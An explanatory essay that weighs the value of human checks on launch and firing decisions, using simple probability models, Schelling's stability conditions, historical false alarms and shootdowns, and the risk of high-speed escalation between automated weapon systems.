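Under joint authority, the officer will sometimes reject a real alarm. If that happens 1 time in 10, the share of attacks that the country answers in time falls from 99 to 89 per cent. Over 10,000 crisis days, the officer would prevent about 9 mistaken wars, each with a loss of 80, and would fail to act on about 10 more real attacks. Each of those failures adds a loss of 20, the difference between being struck first and striking first. The officer therefore prevents a total loss of about 750 and adds one of about 200.

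This holds even though the prime minister, with only the satellite to go on, would do better to strike than to wait. Like the radar, an officer who can usually tell false alarms from real ones adds new information. But the benefit depends on secure forces. If striking first meant a loss of only 50 instead of 80, the officer would prevent losses of about 470 but add losses of about 495. A government with vulnerable missiles could then have a reason, by its own calculations, to remove the officer from the decision.

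Under separate authority, either the machine or the officer can launch without the other. If the officer, acting alone, would also launch by mistake on 1 quiet day in 1,000, the two error rates add up to about 1 in 500. That is twice the rate for the machine alone and forty times the rate under joint authority with an attentive officer. But separate authority catches more real attacks. If the officer misses 1 in 10 and the machine 1 in 100, and their misses are independent, they both miss only 1 in 1,000. Separate authority therefore suits a government that fears missing an attack much more than starting a war by mistake.

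In Barrett and colleagues' model, a false alarm leads to war only if officials pass it up to their leaders and the leaders decide to launch, so the model multiplies the probabilities of those two steps. Either country can start the war, so the model adds the two countries' risks, and even a careful government's citizens are still exposed to the other government's mistakes.

### How one side's fear raises the other's

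The prior, which we have so far treated as a fixed number, depends partly on the neighbour, which has its own satellite and its own fear of a mistaken attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling first tried to model this with an endless series of probabilities: that the other side wants to attack, that it thinks we want to, that it thinks we think it wants to, and so on. He dropped the idea because nothing connected one term to the next, so each would have to be guessed separately.

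His first working model was the game in which each player has a known chance of attacking against its own better judgment. Its rule for waiting is more general than *p* < *F*/*S*. A player should wait while the odds of the other attacking are lower than the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from mistakenly failing to attack. In the island example those losses are 80 and 20, so the prime minister should wait until an attack is four times as likely as not, again a probability of 0.8.

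In this game, the prime minister can be better off without the ability to surprise the neighbour, provided the neighbour knows that it is gone. Suppose the neighbour has a 60 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, and leave aside the prime minister's own chance of a mistake. With Schelling's values for peace and for each kind of attack, attacking is worth 0.2 to the prime minister and waiting is worth 0.1. The prime minister therefore attacks, the neighbour foresees this and attacks too, and both end up with 0. If the prime minister could not achieve surprise, attacking would be worth 0 and waiting would still be worth 0.1, so neither side would choose to attack.

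Fear can build up gradually only in Schelling's other model, in which two worried governments keep making their warning systems more sensitive. Each chooses the best settings for its system given the other's current settings, without considering how the other will respond.

In a simplified version of the model, each side's daily chance of attacking is 0.5 per cent plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances settle at 1 per cent, which is the crisis prior used above. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 5 per cent. If each adds the whole of it, they never settle. Schelling's general condition for stability is that the product of the two reactions is less than 1. Wilson worked out a sample case of the full model and found two equilibrium points, only one of which was stable.

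A higher prior makes later checks less useful. A silent radar brings *p* down to 9 per cent when the prior is 1 per cent, but only to 34 per cent when the prior is 5 per cent. Once the prior is above about 29 per cent, a silent radar no longer brings *p* below the prime minister's threshold. In a badly frightened government, an officer's report that the radar shows nothing may therefore not change anyone's mind.

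Schelling thought that fear does not always feed on itself in this way. If the neighbour's warning system improves, a mistaken attack is less likely to achieve surprise and so leaves the attacker worse off, which gives the prime minister a reason to be cautious. He also found that if both sides were equally likely to attack irrationally, and had to have identical warning systems, they would do best with none. Each would be as likely to gain from the other's missed warnings as to lose from its own, so the only net effect of the systems would be wars over false alarms. This does not hold if a side would prefer a successful surprise attack to peace, because some warning is then needed to deter it from attacking.

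### Unknown odds and intermediate choices

Nobody knows the true prior probability of an attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that the probabilities in such a calculation may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, but declined to estimate the probability of such a war, which they said would take "considerable guesswork". Historians disagree about how close those incidents came to war.

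The calculation is useful even when the prior is uncertain. If the prime minister's advisers put the prior anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, the satellite alarm alone gives a *p* of 50 to 98 per cent, and the right decision depends on which adviser is right. If the independent radar then detects nothing, the range falls to between 1 and 34 per cent, and every adviser should agree to wait. A good second check is therefore especially valuable to a government that is unsure of the prior.

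Governments also have more options than striking or waiting. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) compared four launch policies for the United States, including launching while under attack and launching only after impact, and the best choice depended partly on how reliable the warning was. Governments can also prepare without launching anything. Suppose the prime minister can move mobile missiles out of their garages. This adds a loss of 2, because it may alarm the neighbour, but it reduces the loss from being struck first from 100 to 84. Waiting then leads to an average loss of about 78 even when *p* is 91 per cent, so it is better than striking even before the radar has reported.

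The people who watch the sensors have to allow for the time such preparations take. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) treats an analyst's decision to alert a leader as balancing the risk of a false alert against the risk of a missed one, given the lead time that the response plans assume. If the missiles need twenty minutes to leave their garages, the analyst has to alert the prime minister earlier, and on weaker evidence, than if they need five. This leads to more false alarms, each of which tempts the government to do more than move its missiles.

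RAND warns of one-sided crises, in which only one country thinks war may be near. If the neighbour believes the island dispute is cooling, it may go ahead with a missile test scheduled months earlier. The prime minister's satellite will correctly detect the launch, and the prime minister will judge the report against a prior of 1 in 100.

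## What a human check contributes, and the record of near misses

In the island example, the officer who had to approve a launch was worth having because that officer could usually tell a false alarm from a real one. That was an assumption. There is some evidence of what people really do with doubtful alarms, though it is thin and in places disputed. Those who want a person to keep approving each use of force draw on it for an argument with five premises:

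1. Warning and weapon systems sometimes make mistakes.
2. A person can notice some mistakes that the machine cannot.
3. That person has the time and the authority to act on the doubt.
4. When people are unsure, they tend to hold back.
5. Nothing else would do the same job.

If all five are true, removing the person makes mistaken attacks and unwanted escalation more likely. Without the fifth, a navy could replace the officer with a second radar and lose nothing. The argument also assumes that people prevent more mistaken attacks than they cause. That assumption is fairly safe on the frigate's "ask" setting, since the officer can only turn down shots that the machine proposes. It is less safe when people also identify the target.

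### The human as fail-safe

A fail-safe brings a system to a harmless state when part of it fails. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) applied the idea to people. He distinguished three roles that an operator may have in an attack. An essential operator is needed for the weapon to work, a moral agent judges whether the attack is worth the harm, and a fail-safe steps in if the weapon malfunctions or the situation has changed.

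An American F-15E crew did all three over Serbia in April 1999. They were steering a missile by remote control towards what their orders described as a radar. Twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared, and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field. A satellite-guided bomb would not have needed steering, but a crew able to watch the target and abort the attack could still have acted as a fail-safe.

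Scharre's argument depends on people and machines failing in different ways. Software follows its instructions even in situations its programmers did not foresee. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces will probably take it for an enemy trick, and one who receives his own base's coordinates as a target will assume a typing error. The radar in the island example was useful for the same reason.

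Scharre also argued that a person can be useful after failing to stop the first mistake. He measured risk by "damage potential", the harm a system can do before somebody corrects it, which depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, with people in the loop both times. Scharre accepted that human error contributed, but the crews quickly regained control once they saw a problem. The Tornado was lost because the Patriot system mistook it for a missile and the aircraft's identification signal failed, and both faults could easily have happened together again. A day later an F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. Scharre thought that a Patriot working alone might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft until it ran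 out of missiles, and that other batteries with the same flaw might have done the same.

Suppose a fault makes the frigate's system classify every aircraft on one air route as hostile, and ten airliners fly that route in a night. If the system is set to "fire", the ship shoots at all ten. Suppose instead that an officer with poor judgment must approve each shot, and that this officer approves half of the bad ones but switches the system off once one proves to be a mistake. The ship then shoots at one airliner at most if the mistake is discovered before the next aircraft arrives, but at about five if all ten arrive within a minute.

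The Patriot losses are only modest evidence for this, because no army ran the same campaign with unattended batteries for comparison. The crews also did not prevent the loss of the F-18 ten days after the Tornado, although Scharre attributes that second loss to a different and rarer cause.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Warning systems make mistakes. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reported on the American system for the Senate. The system's satellites detect the heat of rocket motors, but other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers at the main command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and another 147, almost two a week, about detections that might have threatened North America. They held four threat assessment conferences,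 which bring in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and no missile attack conferences, which bring in the president.

Real objects triggered two of those four alarms. In October 1979 a radar detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a missile launched from a submarine. The White House aide William Odom took the call at four in the morning and later told his superior that it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, noted that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

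The other two alarms did not correspond to any real event. On 9 November 1979, data simulating a mass Soviet attack got into the live display at NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command. *NORAD False Alarm*, by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), a set of White House papers, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. But the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command also received data directly from the sensors, and within a minute their officers saw that it did not match the display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and showed none, and the satellites had detected no launches.

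According to Brown, officers judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

Several details of this incident are disputed. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces did. Brown had better access to the records, but he also had a reason to be reassuring. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the popular version, in which a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. However, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer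 or both had been at fault.

In the best-known story from these years, told by Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Odom then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the call to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to decide, and he waited for confirmation. Yet in Gates's telling he was already convinced that the United States had to hit back, and the reason to doubt the attack came from the other warning systems.

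The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes a false alarm on 3 June 1980. The display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles from submarines, and soon afterwards 200. In less than two minutes the command sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. After six minutes its display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display showed nothing for twelve minutes, then 200 missiles, then another 220 that had supposedly already landed.

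A faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that relayed NORAD's messages to the other command posts caused the false alarm. NORAD tested the lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route and showed no missiles.

Officers told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that they had concluded within minutes the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and command posts were receiving different numbers. Brown thought the duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the start, because the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the false totals.

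Even so, the incident lasted more than half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference automatically set off further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was happening. Three days later, while NORAD was running the same equipment to try to reproduce the fault, the false numbers came back and the bomber crews started their engines again.

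Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, which left the officer no room for judgment. After June, the command changed the rule so that, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors.

Starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse, and Hart and Goldwater called it prudent and denied that the United States had been anywhere near launching a nuclear war. Congressional auditors at the GAO recalled in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions may be fair, since a bomber with its engines running is still far from attacking. But the other side can react to precautions too. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet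 officers might respond to an American alert and start a chain reaction, a Pentagon official could only say they hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same false alarms could have ended worse in a tense period, or if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test.

### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow where officers checked alarms from a new system of Soviet warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the system reported a missile launch in the United States, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite detected sunlight reflected by high clouds above a missile base in Montana. Its designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out background light, but near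 the autumn equinox the sun could line up with the missile fields and the satellite so that clouds reflected sunlight towards it.

The satellites could give Soviet leaders perhaps 30 minutes of warning, and ground radars up to 15. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists the fact that the radars had detected nothing among Petrov's reasons for doubt. That cannot have meant much in the first minutes, because real missiles would still have been below the horizon. His other reasons applied immediately. He distrusted the new satellites, and he believed that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack. An attack with five missiles made no sense to him, so he reported a false alarm.

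In the island crisis, the probability of a real attack was 91 per cent after the satellite alarm. Suppose only 1 real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, but half of all false alarms look like that. Learning that there are only five then divides the odds of a real attack by 50, which lowers the probability to about 17 per cent. Petrov reasoned this way, and his reasoning is the best evidence in the record that a person can notice what a machine cannot. He used a belief about how governments start wars, which no infrared sensor measures. The belief could have been wrong. A small first strike on Moscow's command posts would have looked much the same on his screen.

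It is less clear whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Forden and colleagues think the alarm may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov's later account suggests that its officers were phoning him for information. There were at least three levels of command between his bunker and a decision to launch. Soviet forces were also organised mainly to retaliate after an attack, so the leadership would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. Petrov dismissed the false alarm at an early stage, and there would have been several later chances to catch it.

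His superiors investigated his conduct instead of thanking him, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for equipment that had gone into service too soon. An officer who expects that treatment has a reason to pass the next alarm along and leave others to question it.

### The submarine B-59

The most famous near miss of the Cuban missile crisis occurred on 27 October 1962, and it was not caused by a machine malfunction. American warships were using practice depth charges to try to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's batteries were nearly flat, and the National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns aboard the Soviet submarines in the area. B-59's crew had been out of contact for two days, and the last news they received had suggested that war might be close.

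The better-known of the two versions of what happened comes from the radio-intercept officer, Vadim Orlov. In his account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided while still submerged that war might have begun and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready, but Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was aboard and talked him into surfacing instead.

Two other officers, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, remembered a second, more dangerous moment. Peace News summarises their accounts from a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy. After B-59 surfaced, an American patrol plane flew over it, firing tracer rounds and dropping flares. Savitsky took this for an attack, hurried below and ordered the torpedo prepared. The signals officer, following with a searchlight, got stuck in the conning tower. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw an American destroyer signalling an apology with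 its lamp and shouted down to stop.

None of these three officers witnessed the exchange on the bridge, according to the National Security Archive (2022). Arkhipov did, but he left out his own part in his only public account, from 1997. He said only that a captain blinded by searchlights might have dived and then assumed he was at war. In the Archive's reconstruction, Savitsky could not get down the blocked stairway, so his order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. In Peace News's version, the crew afterwards closed the torpedo tube doors, which suggests that preparations had started. The submarine commanders kept the episode out of their report to Moscow and tried to suppress it for almost 40 years.

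In both versions, one person created the danger and another stopped it. This supports requiring two officers to agree before firing a nuclear weapon, and Peace News notes that Savitsky needed the consent of both Arkhipov and the political officer. It is weaker evidence that people handle an ambiguous attack better than machines. In the second version, Arkhipov knew something Savitsky did not because he was standing where he could see the lamp, and the searchlight had jammed in the tower by chance, which gave him a few extra seconds.

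### Two airliners

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighters. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship's missiles destroyed the aircraft, Iran Air flight 655, and killed all 290 people aboard.

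The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and sending a civilian identification code. But men in the control room reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a code that they associated with an Iranian F-14 fighter. The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what was on their screens. The flight was 27 minutes late, which made it harder to match with the timetable. When one officer suggested that it might be an airliner, the captain acknowledged the remark and went on preparing to fire.

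The ship's system had the right data, but the crew got it wrong. An automatic system might still have shot down the airliner, which was closing on the ship and did not answer repeated radio warnings. A system programmed to fire on those two facts would have fired. The same choice about when to fire arises on the frigate in the strait, whichever mode its weapon system is set to.

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 left Tehran on the morning of 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq. Iranian air defence crews were expecting American retaliation. A Revolutionary Guards crew with a short-range missile launcher shot the airliner down, killing all 176 people aboard. According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the crew had moved the launcher without realigning its radar, so an aircraft climbing out of the city's main airport seemed to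 be flying towards Tehran. The operator could not reach his headquarters. The rules required approval before firing, but he fired without it. A senior Guards commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

This account comes from Iran's government, which has an interest in blaming a junior crew. A Canadian government team found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, but it called the explanation incomplete and held senior Iranian officials responsible for leaving the airspace open.

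If the Iranian account is right, the operator broke a rule that was meant to prevent the launch, and a lock that opened only with a code from headquarters would have saved the aircraft. The crew also launched a second missile about half a minute after the first, too soon for anyone to discover that the first had been a mistake. Having a person at the controls therefore did not stop the run of errors in the way Scharre would hope.

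These two cases are hard to reconcile with the premise that people hold back when they are unsure. One difference from the nuclear alarms is how much the people involved stood to lose by waiting. An officer at the Pentagon in 1980 could wait because American submarines would survive whatever happened, and bombers with their engines running might too. Rogers thought he could lose his ship if he waited. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship in the Gulf, the USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the Stark had not fired a shot. People seem to hold back when waiting puts less at risk, as Schelling's argument about secure forces would predict.

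The work was also divided differently. NORAD assessed attacks, and other commands would have responded to them. Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep those two duties apart because both would arise under enormous pressure and call for different judgments. In the Vincennes's control room, people who were already in a gunfight both assessed the threat and responded to it.

### Whether something else could do the job

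In 1979 and 1980, the decisive step was comparing NORAD's display with the direct lines from the sensors. Officers made the comparison, but they could do so only because engineers had laid separate lines, and Brown credited both. A computer can make the same comparison, and a rule that flags any reported attack no sensor has detected would have caught both alarms within seconds.

Most of the repairs that followed were technical. NORAD added software to check that each outgoing message matched the input data, and a screen that let its staff see for the first time what they were sending to everyone else. It also stopped using the attack-warning format to test its lines. After Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a second angle, so that sunlight could not cause a false reading in both views at once.

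Careful procedure can also make an error obvious to almost anyone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two tests on successive days in March 1980 in which simulated data entered the system as real. In one, an operator in Australia had put a switch in the wrong position. A general was monitoring the test and all the users had been given 72 hours' notice of it, so they recognised the problem at once and no forces reacted.

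These measures work only against faults that somebody has already thought of. After 3 June 1980 NORAD installed software to catch that day's error, but the software missed it when it recurred on 6 June. The officers recognised the error again. Nobody had written a rule to cover a display that reported 220 missiles as having landed while the people reading it were still alive. For faults that engineers have seen before, a second sensor or a few lines of code may do as well as an officer or better. The fifth premise is much more plausible for unforeseen faults, which presumably remain in a warning system that has never been through a nuclear war.

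A human check can also become less reliable as false alarms accumulate. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Brown promised Carter that repeated false alarms would not cause officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noted that the controllers had handled erroneous data well, but asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack that an enemy had deliberately preceded with erroneous data. The opposite danger to ignoring alarms is that people simply come to trust the machine.

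### What near misses can prove

Every nuclear near miss on record is a case in which the safeguards were good enough, because an alarm that ended in nuclear war would not be counted as a near miss. Shootdowns are a selected sample in the other direction. Flight 655 is widely known because the crew fired, while a crew that tracks an airliner for three minutes and lets it pass leaves at most a log entry. Counting Petrov and Arkhipov as two successes and the Vincennes and the Tehran launcher as two failures therefore does not show how often people get it right.

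The record is also incomplete. NORAD's spokesmen thought computers and communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept count before June 1980. During another false alarm, on 28 May 1980, one display showed 2,020 missiles and another showed 9,000 for a few seconds. The National Security Archive did not know of it until Brown's memo came to light decades later.

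Hart and Goldwater's figures are valuable because they include the uneventful cases, but they provide little evidence about rare disasters. If each of the four serious alarms had carried a 1 in 10 chance of a mistaken launch, all four would still have ended harmlessly about two times in three. If each had carried an even chance, they would have done so one time in sixteen. The true risk was surely far lower, since several more people and procedures stood between those conferences and a launch, but we can conclude that only because we know the procedures, as four good outcomes are too few to establish it.

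The alarms of 1979 and 1980 also came when no one had a particular reason to expect an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists thinks that low tension in 1979 made officers sceptical from the start. Relations with Moscow were already poor, but much less tense than in October 1962. As the arithmetic in the island example shows, an officer who distrusts an alarm in a quiet year will nearly always be right. Correctly dismissing the same alarms during a crisis would be much better evidence of judgment.

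Wars provide a larger sample than near misses. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), which Horowitz and colleagues cite, the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found only three that began as pre-emption: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He argued that the political consequences of attacking first often restrain leaders even when they see a military advantage in it.

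Reiter's low count, like the scarcity of accidental wars, may mean that strategists have overstated the danger or that checks on decisions have worked. The count can't show which, because it leaves out the crises in which a leader considered striking first and decided against it. People also made all the decisions behind the count, so the figure might not stay low if software made them.

If strategists have overstated the danger of such attacks, that strengthens the case for a human check on balance, because the rarer the attacks are, the more likely any warning of one is to be false.

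## Speed and the interaction of automated forces

Altmann and Sauer describe a crisis in which two automated forces react to each other in less than six seconds, before an officer on either side can step in. In November 1979, American officers needed about six minutes to establish that a display showing many Soviet missiles was wrong. Altmann and Sauer's argument is the most serious one against taking people out of decisions to fire, because it would hold even if machines were as good as people at telling a fighter from an airliner.

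Suppose both governments in the island dispute have replaced their patrols in the strait with swarms of armed drones that coordinate with one another. Each government thinks war may be near, and the swarms fly within range of each other. A swarm that waits for instructions may not survive to use its weapons, so programmers on each side have written its reaction to an attack in advance, which may be to evade or shoot back. Then one swarm's sensors detect an attack that isn't happening. Altmann and Sauer suggest that sunlight resembling a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side, or a malfunction could cause such an error. The swarm counter-attacks. The other swarm now detects a real attack, and its program responds.

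From then on, each side's sensors correctly show that its swarm is under attack, and more accurate sensors would only confirm this. Neither navy could have tested the exchange beforehand, because neither has the other's software and nobody can work through all the ways two swarms might respond to each other.

Altmann and Sauer conclude that such an exchange could turn a crisis into a war, or make an existing war more violent. The swarms could not do that by themselves, because once the shooting stopped, the two governments would still have to decide how to respond, each with recordings of the other side firing. Schelling's point about decisions would still apply, unless the governments had automated their longer-range weapons too. But they would have lost the chance to decide before the first shot, when backing down was easier.

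Whether the exchange grows depends on how strongly each program responds. Suppose each shot draws 1.5 shots in reply on average, and each reply takes five seconds. The twelfth reply, a minute after the first shot, would be about 130 shots, if the swarms had that many. If each shot draws only half a shot in reply on average, the exchange ends after about two shots in all. The exchange dies out when the product of the two sides' reactions is less than 1, which is Schelling's condition for stability between two nervous governments.

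Speed affects how far the exchange escalates before someone can stop it. Two admirals who escalated by the same proportion with each reply, but took a day over each one, would also reach 130 shots on the twelfth reply, but they would have had eleven nights to reconsider.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators cannot see or did not expect. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads straight to the next because there is "no slack or buffer or give" between parts, as Perrow puts it in a passage quoted in UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). Perrow called these "normal accidents" because they are bound to happen eventually, not because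 they are common. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Scharre recounts that several automatic safety devices had come on and the operators had reacted within 13 seconds, but a valve had stuck open and its indicator light had failed too. The operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that the valve was open.

Perrow's theory predicts an accident sooner or later, so it is compatible with almost any safety record. Scharre accepts that nuclear power and space travel have become safer since the 1970s. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, presents Perrow's theory alongside a more optimistic one, high reliability theory. Its supporters point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where good organisation and constant practice have kept accidents rare. Perrow's theory is a good reason not to expect perfect safety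 from automated weapons, but it gives no estimate of how often they will fail or whether they will fail more often than people.

War also differs from a power plant, where everyone involved wants the system to run safely. An enemy may jam a weapon, feed it false data, or learn how it behaves and provoke it. UNIDIR notes that a commander may therefore not want weapons to be too predictable, although predictable weapons are easier to make safe.

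### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Rivals' automated systems already interact at high speed in financial markets. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length from the official report on the best-known failure, written by the staffs of two US regulators.

At 2:32 p.m., with markets already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 index of American shares. Its program was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, were among the first buyers, but later sold aggressively as buyers became scarce. Trading volume during the crash and recovery was nearly eight times its earlier level. Because the fund's program followed volume, heavier trading by others made it sell faster.

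The price of the contract fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, outstanding orders to buy had dropped below 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

The five-second pause probably helped by briefly stopping everyone from racing to trade first, since five seconds is too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong in a market. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more such pauses, followed by an orderly reopening that makes traders coordinate. An official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

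The pause covered only the futures contract, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those securities' 2:40 prices. Regulators approved a new rule the next month. According to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), it stops trading in a share on every US exchange for five minutes if the share's price rises or falls by 10 per cent within five minutes.

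Researchers still dispute the cause of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made it worse but did not start it. Scharre reports that in 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market that day, and a senior regulator called the trader's conduct "at least significantly responsible" for one of the conditions behind the crash. If that is right, the military comparison is more worrying, because a third party who wanted a war could try to set off two swarms.

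### Stopping both sides

A stock exchange can halt all trading because every trade goes through its computers and every trader has accepted its rules. In war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". A prime minister can order the country's own swarm to stop, but a neighbouring country's may keep firing. Military losses, such as sunken ships, are also harder to reverse than financial ones. In the 2010 flash crash, most share prices had recovered by 3:08 p.m.

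The comparison with markets also makes the problem look harder than it is in one respect, because a spiral between two sides can end when one of them stops. In another of Altmann and Sauer's examples, the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million in April 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. Neither program needed an absurd rule for this to happen. If one seller always charges slightly less than a rival, and the rival always charges a quarter more than the first seller, both prices rise by almost a quarter each round. Nobody had bought the book when one seller eventually noticed and intervened, without any authority stepping in.

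A navy could do the same in advance. If the neighbour's swarm answers each shot with 1.5 shots, but the prime minister's swarm answers with only half a shot, the product is 0.75 and the exchange dies out. The prime minister can set that limit without the neighbour's agreement. It would weaken the defence against a real attack, so a government can accept it only if its important forces would survive one, as Schelling argued about missiles and bombers.

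An agreement to limit both sides' swarms would cost each side less, but neither could easily check that the other was complying. Inspectors once measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that no comparable measurement exists for AI. Altmann and Sauer add that a government could show inspectors one version of its software and restore the previous version within minutes.

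### The pressure to decide faster

Governments may see all this and automate anyway, because each expects the other to. In March 2016 Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would give machines authority to act only where events outpace human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare. He added, in a remark quoted by Altmann and Sauer, that a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force the country to reconsider. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press that Ukraine must out-decide its enemy and that its survival is at stake, in an interview that appears in NDTV's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*.

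The frigate's captain faces the same pressure. Suppose an automated ship wins 8 fights in 10 against a ship that waits for an officer's approval, and two ships of the same kind are evenly matched. Switching to "fire" then raises the captain's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent if the neighbour's ships wait for approval, and from 20 to 50 per cent if they are automated. Each side therefore gains by switching, whatever the other does. If both switch, they are evenly matched again but have less time to correct a mistake.

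That calculation leaves out the fights that automation starts by mistake. If the neighbour has automated and there is a 1 in 100 chance that it attacks tonight, switching to "fire" cuts the captain's risk of losing the ship to such an attack from 0.8 to 0.5 per cent. But the captain will also lose half of any mistaken fights, so the switch helps only if the chance of starting one tonight is below 0.6 per cent. Nobody can measure that chance before a crisis. The calculation also counts only the loss of the ship. The prime minister has to consider the war that a mistaken fight could start, and so has reason to forbid a setting that the captain wants.

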